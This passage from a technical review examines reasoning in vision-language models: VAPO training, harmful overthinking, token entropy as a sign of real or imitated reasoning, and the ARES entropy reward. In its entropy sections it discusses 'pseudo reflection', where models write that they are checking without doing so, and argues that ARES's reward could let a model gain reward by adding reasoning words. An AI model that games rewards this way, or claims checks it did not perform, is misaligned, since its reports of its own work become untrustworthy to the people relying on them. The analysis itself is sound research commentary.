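Tian and colleagues also propose a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), which rewards a model for remaining able to judge whether claims about the image are true as it reasons. Before training, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each image, half of them false, such as "The right-angle square marks the angle at vertex B." GPT-5 is not given the question, so the reasoning chain is unlikely to reveal which claims are true.

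During training, the program picks 20 random points in each rollout. At each point, it copies the chain so far, adds a claim and checks whether the model considers "yes" or "no" more likely. The score *s*ₖ is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. The perception reward is a weighted average of these scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\left(\beta\,\frac{a_k}{T}\right)$$

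Here *a*ₖ is the position of the check and *T* is the length of the rollout. With β = 1.5, a check at the end has about 4.5 times the weight of one at the start. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+R_{\mathrm{fmt}}+\gamma\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}=1]\cdot R_{\mathrm{perc}}$$

The first two terms reward a right answer and the required format. The perception reward counts only when the answer is right, so a trivially short chain with a wrong answer gets no perception reward. With γ = 0.1, the perception reward adds at most 0.1.

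That small bonus can still have a large effect. When every rollout in a group is right, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. With VAPO, the rollouts still differ in their perception rewards, which provide the whole signal, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 39,000 questions with each method. VAPO averaged 55.9 over ten benchmarks and plain GRPO 51.5. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, VAPO scored 68.8 and GRPO 64.9 over six benchmarks. The most informative comparisons come from smaller runs with 5,000 training examples, which test what the claims contribute:

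| Training method | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0 |
| GRPO with the claims as extra training questions | 49.3 |
| VAPO with claims that do not depend on visual detail | 49.8 |
| VAPO with claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| VAPO with claims written by the model itself | 51.9 |
| VAPO | 52.5 |

Extra data and a stronger teacher therefore explain little of the gain. The run with extra questions used only five claims per image, but VAPO with five claims still scored 51.0. Directly rewarding attention to the image also barely helped, averaging 51.8 in a full-size run, against 51.6 for GRPO and 56.0 for VAPO. A model can evidently attend to an image without using it well, which is another reason to treat attention curves with caution.

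VAPO's gains do not perfectly fit the visual forgetting explanation. Compared with plain GRPO on the same training data, VAPO gained 5.0 points on six mathematics and logic benchmarks and 3.5 on four general ones. Tian and colleagues conclude that VAPO helps most on vision-heavy tasks, but they base this on a comparison with Vision-R1, which was trained on different data. VAPO beat Vision-R1 by 2.0 points on the mathematics and logic benchmarks and by 3.2 on the general ones. VAPO may simply improve the reading of images, including diagrams, at every stage of the reasoning chain.

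VAPO's chains were about as long as Vision-R1's, averaging 284 tokens compared with 291. Its accuracy kept rising to the end of the chain, so length alone does not cause the harm. All these chains are short by current standards, and the effect could be larger or smaller in models that write thousands of tokens.

### The minimum reasoning budget

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) asked how much reasoning a model needs to reach the right answer, and how often it then abandons that answer. They split each chain of reasoning into steps at its line breaks. Before the first step and after every step, they inserted a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found the answer, which forced it to give one. The minimum reasoning budget is the number of steps before the first right answer, and it depends on both the model and the question.

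Everything after that point is overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues call it verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. They tested five VLMs on six benchmarks and found that many of the questions a model could solve needed no written reasoning at all. The results for VL-Rethinker, the model from Wang and colleagues, are typical:

| Benchmark | No chain | Full chain | Stopping at the first right answer |
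|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| VMCBench (mixed multiple choice) | 77.2 | 79.2 | 87.0 |
| MathVista | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.9 |
| MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 |

The method in the last column can't be used in practice because knowing when to stop requires an answer key. Its lead over the full chain is by definition the rate of harmful overthinking, which was 13.7% of all questions on MMStar. The rate varied across combinations of model and benchmark, such as 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D and 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision.

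Lucky guesses inflate these rates too. A model that picked at random among four options would get the right one at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. Real answers change much less from step to step, but a chain can have dozens of steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. They found less, 11% compared with 24%, and suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting. This is a good argument that guessing isn't the whole explanation, but the two formats contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder.

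Visual errors explain only some of the changes from right to wrong answers. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, identified the main error in each of 4,842 chains that turned a right answer wrong, by comparing the last point at which the answer was right with the final text. In one visual error, a VLM correctly counted six bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right and answered five. For VL-Rethinker, visual errors accounted for 50.5% of the reversals on MMStar but 25.3% on MathVerse, where logical errors were more common. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark.

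Text-only models also change right answers to wrong ones. Qwen3 did so on 22.1% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions and 33.3% of the 2025 AIME problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the initial right answers there are less likely to have been lucky guesses. Visual forgetting therefore adds to a more general instability in long reasoning.

### Stopping earlier does not prevent the harm

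If harmful overthinking came only from excess length, shorter chains should reduce it. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

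Accuracy fell, so the later steps had corrected more answers than they had made wrong. A stable answer can still be wrong, and the rule cannot detect when it is.

The apparent rise in harmful overthinking is less reliable. By the paper's definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of questions the model answered correctly at some point. That share is 76.6% for the full chains and 82.7% under the five-step rule. Cutting a chain short cannot add a right answer to it, so the rates can't all describe the same chains measured in the same way. The data support the claim that early stopping failed to improve accuracy, but not that it made harmful overthinking more common.

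Training a model to choose when to reason looks somewhat better. DualMind-VLM, trained this way, wrote chains about half as long as VL-Rethinker's with almost the same accuracy (66.3 and 66.6). Its harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. That difference is proportionally smaller than the difference in length, and the models also differ in other ways.

### Irrelevant detail from the image

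The image can also lead a model to pad its reasoning. In *VisionPulse*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking's attention to the image token by token. In their example, attention was negligible during remarks such as "Let's check the options" and rose when the model named an object. Xu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole image available at every step makes the model more likely to describe irrelevant details. When asked where a door was relative to a brown square, the model also described the door handle.

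Their method, VisionPulse, needs no training. At each step it keeps only the visual tokens that receive the most attention, and it keeps more of them when total attention to the image is high. When it kept at most 10% of the visual tokens at any step, reasoning chains over seven benchmarks became 12.3% shorter and average accuracy stayed at 72.7%. With a limit of 5%, chains were 11.2% shorter and accuracy fell to 71.4%.

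Removing visual tokens does not by itself shorten reasoning chains. Three older methods that choose the tokens once at the start made chains 18% to 108% longer at the 5% level and greatly reduced accuracy. A version of VisionPulse that kept a random number of tokens at each step left length unchanged on the three benchmarks where Xu and colleagues tested it. The choice of visual detail therefore affects length. But Xu and colleagues did not count irrelevant sentences, so only examples support the claim that removing such sentences accounts for the shorter chains.

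In one of those examples, the question is whether the traffic lights are green. With the full image, the model reasons that they are probably red because the cars have stopped. With VisionPulse, it reads the lights themselves. It answers "no" both times. Too much visual detail and too little visual grounding can occur together, as they did here when the model relied on the cars instead of the lights.

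### Chains that deny seeing the image

Skywork-R1V3's false statement that it can't see the image is better evidence of copied text than of visual forgetting, even though it looks like lost contact with the image. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, the statement appeared only in reasoning chains, never in the final response.

The 47 MMMU answers that contained the sentence were less accurate, but this is only a correlation. Deleting the sentence and letting the model continue from the same point would test whether it causes errors, but the Skywork team did not try this. Even if the sentence caused the entire gap, removing it would correct only about 12 answers and raise the overall score from 76.0% to 77.3%.

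### Questions that need reasoning

Reasoning still helps with many visual questions, especially those with several steps. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with reasoning chains on 12 types of task. These are the average changes for the tasks with the clearest effects:

| Task | Change with a reasoning chain |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
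| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating objects in an image | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Other comparisons also show that reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, thinking mode raised scores by 3.9 points on questions that combine several frames but lowered them by 1.0 on questions about the current view. Caldarella and colleagues found that R1-VL scored 26.2 on MathVerse without a reasoning chain and 52.8 with one, a gain much larger than its 15.7% rate of harmful overthinking. Difficulty also matters within a subject. Xiao and colleagues found that a model with longer chains did worse on easy geometry.

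The divide between perception and reasoning has exceptions. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that thinking mode helped every model at every level of its visual puzzles, and that open models scored close to chance without it.

Jin and colleagues also found that remarks questioning the reasoning became more common towards the middle of the chain, while remarks about checking the image fell steadily. When the researchers covered essential parts of the image with a mosaic, reasoning models wrote more remarks of both kinds but seldom declined to answer. This is some of the clearest evidence of pseudo-reasoning about images, because a real check would have shown that the information was missing.

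Some reported losses may come from token limits rather than from reasoning itself, so a fair test of whether reasoning harms perception has to let the model finish. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking mode with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens lowered the average score of 12 open models from 29.2 to 20.2 on estimating volume and from 55.8 to 48.4 on counting visible floors. Skywork-R1V3 also did worse with that limit than with no reasoning chain, but it beat its no-chain score when the limit rose to about 4,000 tokens (72.3%) and improved further at 8,000 (75.2%).

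## Reading token entropy as a sign of real or imitated reasoning

The word "wait" looks the same whether a model is about to recheck something or is repeating a pattern from its training data. Some researchers therefore examine token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Recording it while an open model writes takes almost no extra computation and requires no answer key, but high and low values are hard to interpret.

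### Entropy at the word "wait"

The Skywork team used entropy to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Some checkpoints wrote in a reasoning style and earned high rewards on familiar questions, but the team suspected that they were only repeating patterns. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* describes a method with four steps:

1. Find the positions where a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" opens a new step.
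2. Measure the token entropy there, which the team calls critical-token entropy.
3. Compare the values across checkpoints.
4. Keep the checkpoints with high values.

The rationale is that a model following a script puts nearly all its probability on one next token at these points, while a model that is really reconsidering spreads it over several. If a model has learned that "Wait" nearly always follows a first answer, it might give "Wait" a probability of 97% and one alternative 3%, for an entropy of 0.13. If "Wait", "So" and "Therefore" are equally likely, the entropy is 1.10.

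The description does not specify whether the entropy is for the choice of "Wait" or for the words after it. The two can differ, because a model could have high entropy when choosing whether to write "Wait" yet always write the same empty check afterward.

The evidence is a correlation, which the team calls strong, between critical-token entropy and MMMU accuracy across checkpoints of one model. This supports using entropy as a low-compute way to choose among that model's checkpoints, but it doesn't establish that entropy separates real reasoning from imitation. Entropy and accuracy may both have changed with the number of training steps, in which case anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with accuracy. The correlation is also across whole checkpoints, so it can't show which individual uses of "wait" begin a real check.

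The Skywork team had the models needed for a better test, because it had trained one copy of the cold-start model with reinforcement learning and another to imitate example chains. If critical-token entropy detects imitation, it should be clearly lower in the copy trained to imitate. The team reported accuracy for both copies but not entropy.

A study of a text-only model provides some independent support. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy in the mathematics solutions of Qwen2.5-Base-7B. Connecting words such as "because" and "however" had higher average entropy than other tokens, and so did sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check". Checking therefore tends to happen when the model is uncertain, as the Skywork rationale requires. But the researchers identified these sentences by keyword, so they did not separate real checks from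 empty ones.

### Why average entropy misleads

Training software usually reports the average entropy of all tokens. In the Skywork run, this average fell between training steps 140 and 220 while the reward rose, so the model seemed to be growing more certain. But tokens with an entropy above 6.8, though still rare, became more frequent over the same steps.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that at first 998 of 1,000 tokens have an entropy of 0.3 and two have an entropy of 7. The average is 0.31. Later, 994 tokens have an entropy of 0.2 and six have an entropy of 7. The average has fallen to 0.24, although the number of high-entropy tokens has tripled.

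The Skywork team suggests that the extra high-entropy tokens reflect more exploration or harder questions. That is possible, but an entropy of 6.8 is oddly high for a point where the model chooses between lines of argument. It is equivalent to a choice among about 900 equally likely tokens if calculated with natural logarithms, or more than 100 with base-2 logarithms. A model choosing between "Wait" and "So" has far fewer likely options. Some of these tokens may instead mark places where the model was no longer reasoning coherently.

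When the team continued training on hard problems at a high learning rate, entropy rose sharply as the model lost behaviour it had already learned. High entropy can therefore also be a sign of failing training, and a rule of keeping the highest-entropy checkpoints would need an upper limit on entropy.

The average can also fall simply because a model gets more questions right. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, studied this in text-only models by separating successful responses from failed ones. They call their framework Reward-Conditioned Entropy Allocation. For a given question, the average token entropy is

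$$H = p_{+}H_{+} + p_{-}H_{-}$$

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of successful and failed responses, and *H*₊ and *H*₋ are their average entropies. If failed responses have an entropy of 0.6 and successful ones 0.3, a model that succeeds 25% of the time has an average entropy of 0.525. The average falls to 0.375 at a success rate of 75%, although neither kind of response has become more certain.

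Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods. Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models they compared. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions produce more failures, so the researchers repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight successful and eight failed responses. The difference remained in all 12 models, and the confidence interval ruled out equal entropy in 10. Only 40 to 57 questions per model qualified, and each training run used a single random seed.

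Differences in overall entropy did not consistently match differences in accuracy between the models. One method, GTPO, pushed entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for ordinary GRPO. The method with the best average accuracy also differed between the two model sizes.

These results are compatible with Skywork's correlation, which compares checkpoints rather than individual responses. Higher entropy at "wait" can go with higher accuracy across checkpoints even though higher overall entropy goes with failure among the responses of any one checkpoint. Anyone who used Skywork's rule to judge single responses could therefore easily mistake a sign of failure for a sign of success.

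### A real choice and a confused one

The triangle from the first section has angles of 50° at A and 60° at B. Suppose the question now asks for the exterior angle at C, which is 110°. The probabilities in the two cases below are invented.

In the first case, the diagram is clear. The model has calculated that the interior angle at C is 70° and the exterior angle is therefore 110°. It gives "So" a probability of 45%, "Alternatively" 40% and "The" 15%, for an entropy of 1.01. "So" would lead straight to the answer, while "Alternatively" would lead to a second method, adding the two opposite interior angles, which also gives 110°. High entropy here reflects a real choice between finishing and checking the answer independently.

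In the second case, the label at A is blurred. The model has written "A is 50°" and gives the next token a 45% probability of being "So", 40% of being "Wait" and 15% of being "The". The entropy is again high, at 1.01, and here it reflects confusion about the image. After "So", the model answers 110°. After "Wait", it writes that A is 60° and answers 120°, although it has not read the label any better.

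Critical-token entropy would be the same in both cases. Sampling several continuations from that point would tell them apart, because the answers would agree in the first case and differ in the second. Agreement would not prove the answer right, though, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Entropy*, a study of text-only models, that very different distributions can have the same entropy. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. One token with a probability of 90% gives the same entropy if the other 10% is spread evenly over 40 tokens, even though the model has practically decided. A related measure, second-order Rényi entropy, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities, and it gives 0.69 for the first distribution and 0.21 for the second.

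Two studies of reasoning VLMs interpret high entropy at transition words as a warning sign, contrary to Skywork's interpretation. In *Thinking in Uncertainty*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that "because", "however" and "wait" tended to have high entropy and that false descriptions of the image often followed them. Attention to the image was also lower at high-entropy tokens associated with false descriptions. Masking high-entropy tokens lowered accuracy more than masking low-entropy ones, especially early in the chain, so high-entropy tokens evidently influence the answer, though the effect can be good or bad.

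*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted an entropy above 1.0 as high and found that more than 70% of transition words exceeded it. Errors were three times as likely around transition words as in plain description. Because most transition words exceed the threshold, it is of little use for telling real reflection from imitation.

Qian and colleagues also found that after high-entropy transitions, the model reflected without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases. When prompted to reflect, it corrected itself in 8 of 72. In their illustrated example, attention to the image did not recover when the model wrote "Let me check", which they call "pseudo reflection". The samples are small and attention is indirect evidence, but the results show that an uncertain model can write that it is checking its answer and fail to do so successfully.

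### The entropy of the chain as a predictor of errors

Entropy may still help predict which answers are wrong, a more modest use than detecting imitated reasoning. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared the average entropy of the reasoning chain with that of the answer in three VLMs with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph.

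The metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct "yes". A value of 0.5 means that entropy distinguishes the two no better than chance.

| Model | Chain entropy | Answer entropy | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.647 | 0.492 | 34 |
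| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.608 | 0.602 | 17 |

InternVL3 wrote a reasoning chain for only half of the questions, and its row covers the 284 "yes" answers that came with one. Although each model was given 1,000 questions, the comparison depends on very few errors. A single wrong answer can move InternVL3's AUROC by up to 1/17, or 0.059, which is about ten times the gap between its two scores. Two answers could erase GLM's lead. Only Qwen's difference is reasonably large.

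Answer entropy can fail because the chain has already determined the answer. Once a model has written that there is a dog in the picture, it is almost certain to say "yes", whether or not there is one. On the same questions, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers without a chain. This fits the explanation, but the two versions were also trained differently, and the thinking version gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions.

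Chain entropy was not always the best signal. For Qwen on POPE, the number of tokens in the chain scored 0.710, against 0.647 for chain entropy. On HallusionBench, which produced 129 wrong "yes" answers, chain entropy did better than length (0.764 against 0.708). In a smaller test with 300 open-ended and short-answer questions, chain entropy also did better than answer entropy (0.680 against 0.595).

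Entropy does not reveal every error. In 11 of Qwen's 34 wrong "yes" answers on POPE, the chain had lower entropy than the chain for a typical correct "yes". Singal calls these "confident hallucinations". The proportion was lower on HallusionBench, at 14 of 129.

Raghu and Pandev tested three reasoning VLMs on three benchmarks and found broader support for measuring entropy over the whole response. In all nine combinations, average entropy across the reasoning chain and answer was higher when the answer was wrong. When they measured the answer alone, whether wrong answers had higher or lower entropy depended on the model and benchmark.

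Even for whole responses, the direction of the link between entropy and correctness may not hold for every VLM. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 2,000 questions from a multi-step visual reasoning benchmark and found higher entropy throughout the reasoning chain when the answer was right. It used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, while Raghu and Pandev included the Thinking version among their models. The difference in training or in the questions could explain the reversal, but nobody has tested which it is.

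Deng and colleagues then analysed 1,228 responses from the same model, of which 763 contained a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support:

| Measure | Right responses | Hallucinated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy at the first false token | 0.012 | 0.245 |
| Longest run of low-entropy tokens | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| Share of steps with a sharp rise in entropy | 0.085 | 0.101 |

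Hallucinated responses had longer confident stretches and more sudden jumps, which an average could hide. But the first row exaggerates the contrast, because a correct response has no first false token. The researchers used a random position instead, which could fall in the middle of a word or a stock phrase. The first token of a true claim about the image would have been a fairer comparison. The differences in the other two rows are statistically clear but modest.

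For reasoning VLMs, the evidence is good enough to use chain entropy to choose which answers to recheck, after calibration on the model and task. This use identifies likely errors rather than pseudo-reasoning, since a model can reach a right answer with a chain that contributed nothing to it, or reason carefully from a misread label to a wrong answer.

### Visual entropy and divergent thinking

Visual entropy is a measure meant to connect uncertainty to the image. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* to find "divergent thinking", steps in which a model follows associations instead of what is in the image. For example, a model might move from a cake on a table to a birthday party whose guests are about to arrive.

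The researchers divided reasoning chains, mainly from the model R1-Onevision-7B, into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as normal or divergent, and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. Part of that gap comes from the definition of divergence, since a loosely associated remark is more likely to mention something the image does not show.

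Visual entropy differs from token entropy in what it compares. Token entropy looks at all possible words at one position in the text. Visual entropy takes one word, *y*, and looks at all *m* visual tokens of the image. The model's output layer, which normally turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word, does the same for each visual token. If *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability of the word at visual token *i*, the score is

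$$E(y)=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(y)\log p_i(y)$$

The score is low when one part of the image strongly supports a word and high when weak support is spread over many parts. Dividing by log *m* keeps the score between 0 and 1 only if the probabilities add up to 1 across the image. The formula does not ensure this, although Ma and colleagues state that the division keeps the score in that range.

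Failing to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 matters for words with no visual support. With 400 visual tokens, a word with a probability of 1% at every token scores 3.07, while a word with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.001, which looks like strong grounding. With rescaling, both words would score 1. Unless the software rescales the probabilities, a low score can mean either that the image clearly supports the word or that it doesn't support it at all.

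The measure nevertheless separated the labelled segments almost perfectly. A simple statistical model that predicted the labels from visual entropy alone had a pseudo-R² above 0.9, where 0 means no improvement over the base rates and 1 means perfect prediction. The case studies used image descriptions and questions about objects, so it would be useful to know how well this holds for other models and for chains about mathematics.

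Ma and colleagues also tested an intervention that makes words with high visual entropy less likely. When the score passes a threshold, it multiplies each candidate word's probability by *e*^(−α*E*), where α sets the strength. For GRIT-3B, another reasoning VLM, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. Accuracy on the hardest version of POPE rose from 77.5% to 79.8%, so the improvement was not limited to open descriptions, where a model can avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects.

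This is better evidence than a correlation because the intervention changed what the model wrote, but it does not establish that divergent thinking causes hallucinations. The penalty acts directly on poorly supported words and could work for that reason alone. Visual entropy also would not detect redundant reasoning, because a chain could describe the same cake three times and still be well grounded.

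### When certainty comes from the image

The main objection to treating low entropy as a sign of imitation is that a model can also become certain by looking at an image properly. If the label at A clearly reads 50°, a real check should confirm it with very little entropy. *MetaphorStar* (2026) describes this pattern in a VLM that interprets visual metaphors. Factual details from the image tended to have low entropy. Connectors such as "therefore" had high entropy, but so did ordinary words such as "the" and "is".

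In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch by adding noise to the image and recording how much the probabilities changed at each position in the response. Of the 20% of tokens most sensitive to the image, 41% were not among the 20% with the highest entropy. A random 20% of tokens would have missed 80% of them, so entropy is somewhat related to image sensitivity. But a monitor limited to high-entropy tokens would still miss many of the tokens that depend on the image.

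*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model's internal representations of text and image. High-entropy tokens included many verification and correction words, but ranking tokens by entropy did little to separate those closely related to the image from the rest. In this study, entropy mainly reflected uncertainty about language.

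Entropy measured at transition words is not a reliable sign either. According to *ARES* (2025), "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark an important turn in the reasoning, while punctuation can have high entropy for trivial reasons. *ARES* therefore averages entropy over a short window of tokens, a method discussed in the section "Using entropy during training to decide how much to reason".

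The most serious weakness of entropy monitoring is that it can miss a confident answer that no longer depends on the image. Raghu and Pandev give an example in which GLM-4.6V-Flash answered nearly identical questions about two maps, one of them altered to mislead. Its confidence, calculated from entropy, was 87.2% when it got the altered map wrong and 90.2% when it got the unaltered one right. Its attention to the image differed much more, fading during the reasoning about the altered map but holding up for the unaltered one.

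Raghu and Pandev therefore added a second check to the entropy test, rejecting the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention to the image. For GLM, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.94 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, but raised it by 1.87 points on MathVista. The check helped in only 6 of 18 tests across models and benchmarks. Low attention to the image is risky only on some tasks, so a developer would need to know in advance which questions require continued attention to it.

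## Using entropy during training to decide how much to reason

A single high-entropy token is weak evidence of real reasoning, but several teams still use entropy in training. They aim to make the model reason at length only when a question requires it. Their methods adjust the reward, or the credit for individual tokens, according to where the model was uncertain. The teams disagree about whether training should protect uncertain tokens as useful exploration or discourage them as needless branching.

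### Exploration or needless branching

Text-only studies support both views. *HTPO* (2026) treats uncertain tokens, typically connectives such as "however" and "therefore", as the places where a model chooses its direction. *EntroCoT* (2026) treats them as logical junctions that need verification, and describes earlier work that shortened chains by removing low-entropy steps.

*ETR* (2026) interprets frequent spikes in entropy as excessive self-doubt and trains models to have fewer of them. Regulating the average entropy of each reasoning step raised accuracy from 58.1% to 68.0% and cut the average response from 8,474 tokens to 2,745. Regulating the entropy of individual tokens instead cut the average response to 1,536 tokens but lowered accuracy to 56.3%.

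Rewarding uncertain tokens is close to rewarding particular words. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy. Most of the total comes from a few transition words, so average entropy roughly tracks how often those words appear.

### How ARES finds uncertain passages

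*ARES* trains VLMs with 3 and 7 billion parameters to be more uncertain on hard questions and less uncertain on easy ones. The idea comes from the model's own responses, in which right answers contained fewer high-entropy tokens than wrong ones on easy questions and more on hard questions. This pattern is only a correlation. For example, misreading an easy question could cause both the high-entropy tokens and the wrong answer.

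Because single tokens are noisy, the method averages entropy over a window of *w* consecutive tokens:

$$\bar H_t=\frac{H_t+H_{t+1}+\dots+H_{t+w-1}}{w}$$

Windows of 4 to 8 tokens were best at finding the words that *ARES* treats as critical to reasoning. Longer windows, of 16 to 32 tokens, diluted the signal.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of token entropy in each rollout, averaged over the batch. A window of tokens counts as high-entropy if its mean entropy exceeds this threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and the window is four tokens long. A window with entropies of 1.5, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4 counts because its mean is 1.4, but one with entropies of 0.2, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.1 does not, because the single spike raises the mean to only 0.7.

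When a window passes the threshold, the model is supposed to branch, generating extra continuations from that uncertain passage so that training can compare them. However, the algorithm in the appendix of *ARES* has no branching step. It generates complete rollouts for each question, as ordinary GRPO does, so it is unclear whether branching contributed to the results.

### The entropy reward

The reward depends on a question's difficulty, which the program estimates from eight rollouts. A question is easy if at least six rollouts are right, medium if three to five are, and hard if two or fewer are. The program repeats the estimate throughout training, so a hard question can become medium or easy as the model improves.

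Let *N* be the number of high-entropy tokens in a rollout and *N*\* the target for its difficulty group, *d*. With Δ = *N* − *N*\*, the penalty has one of three shapes:

$$g_d(\Delta)=\begin{cases}\max(0,\Delta) & \text{easy}\\ |\Delta| & \text{medium}\\ \max(0,-\Delta) & \text{hard}\end{cases}$$

Easy questions incur a penalty for too many uncertain tokens, hard ones for too few, and medium ones for either. The full reward is

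$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}-\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}]\;\lambda_d\,g_d(\Delta),\qquad \lambda_d=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\mathrm{mean}_d(N)-N^*_d}{\mathrm{var}_d(N)+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose the target for easy questions is 28 uncertain tokens, and the current batch has a mean of 32 and a variance of 100. The multiplier λ is then (32 − 28)/100 = 0.04. A wrong answer with 51 uncertain tokens is 23 over the target, so its reward is −0.04 × 23 = −0.92. A right answer gets the full reward of 1 whether it has 20 uncertain tokens or 51.

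This formula is poorly suited to reducing overthinking because it penalises only wrong answers. If all eight answers to an easy question are right, each earns 1, so nothing encourages the model to drop its repeated checks.

The multiplier is also a problem. *ARES* defines the target as the batch mean, which makes the numerator zero and removes the entropy term. The worked example avoids this by assuming that the target comes from an earlier batch, but the formula would then work backwards for hard questions. If the model became less uncertain on them than the target, the formula should start penalizing it for exploring too little, but the multiplier would be zero because the batch mean would be below the target.

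The software probably used a different reward. The appendix algorithm takes a fixed weight for each difficulty group as an input, instead of calculating it from the batch, and the worked cases there do not fit the formula:

| Question | Uncertain tokens | Target | Answer | Entropy reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 28 | Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Easy | 51 | 28 | Right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
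| Medium | 84 | 55 | Wrong | +0.38 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 24 | 55 | Wrong | +0.19 | 0.19 |

In the second case, the model finds the cosine of an angle, confirms it by another method and then keeps double-checking. Halving its reward is a sensible response to this redundant reasoning. If training worked this way, it penalised correct but wordy answers.

In the third, more worrying case, the model cannot tell what the diagram shows and considers a cube net, a right triangle and a three-dimensional projection in turn. It answers wrongly but earns 0.38 for its many uncertain tokens. This rewards hesitation about the image without requiring the model to read it any better. The appendix describes a bonus on hard questions for extra uncertain tokens, whether or not the answer is right.

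Such a reward could encourage pseudo-reasoning. Elsewhere in its appendix, *ARES* specifies that a high-entropy token counts only if it is on a fixed list of reasoning words, such as "but", "however" and "therefore", which a GPT model helped to select. A VLM could get a higher reward on hard questions by using these words more often when it is uncertain. *ARES* did not test whether the extra words came with real checks.

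### The loosened KL constraint

The method also changes the last term of the GRPO formula, the KL term, which penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Each token gets its own weight:

$$\beta_{i,t}=\beta_d\,\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\begin{cases}\rho<1 & \text{inside an uncertain window}\\ 1 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

With ρ = 0.5, for example, the penalty for drift inside an uncertain window is half the penalty elsewhere, so the model is freer to learn new behaviour at the points where its reasoning could branch. A controller adjusts the overall strength of the constraint to keep drift outside those windows near a set level.

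The *ARES* team calls this constraint a "thinking budget" because limiting drift also limits how much the average response length can change. If no response is longer than *M* tokens, the change is at most

$$M\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here *D*ₖₗ is the drift over a whole response. The inequality is correct but too loose to be useful. If responses are limited to 16,000 tokens and drift averages 0.001 per token over a 3,000-token response, *D*ₖₗ is 3 and the bound allows a change of about 39,000 tokens. The constraint may make training more stable, but this argument does not show that it controls how long the model reasons.

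### Most of the gain comes from the cold start

Before reinforcement learning, the *ARES* team fine-tuned the model on about 224,000 text and image examples, chosen so that harder questions had longer chains. Another VLM attempted each question eight times. For a question it solved with frequency *p*, the target length was

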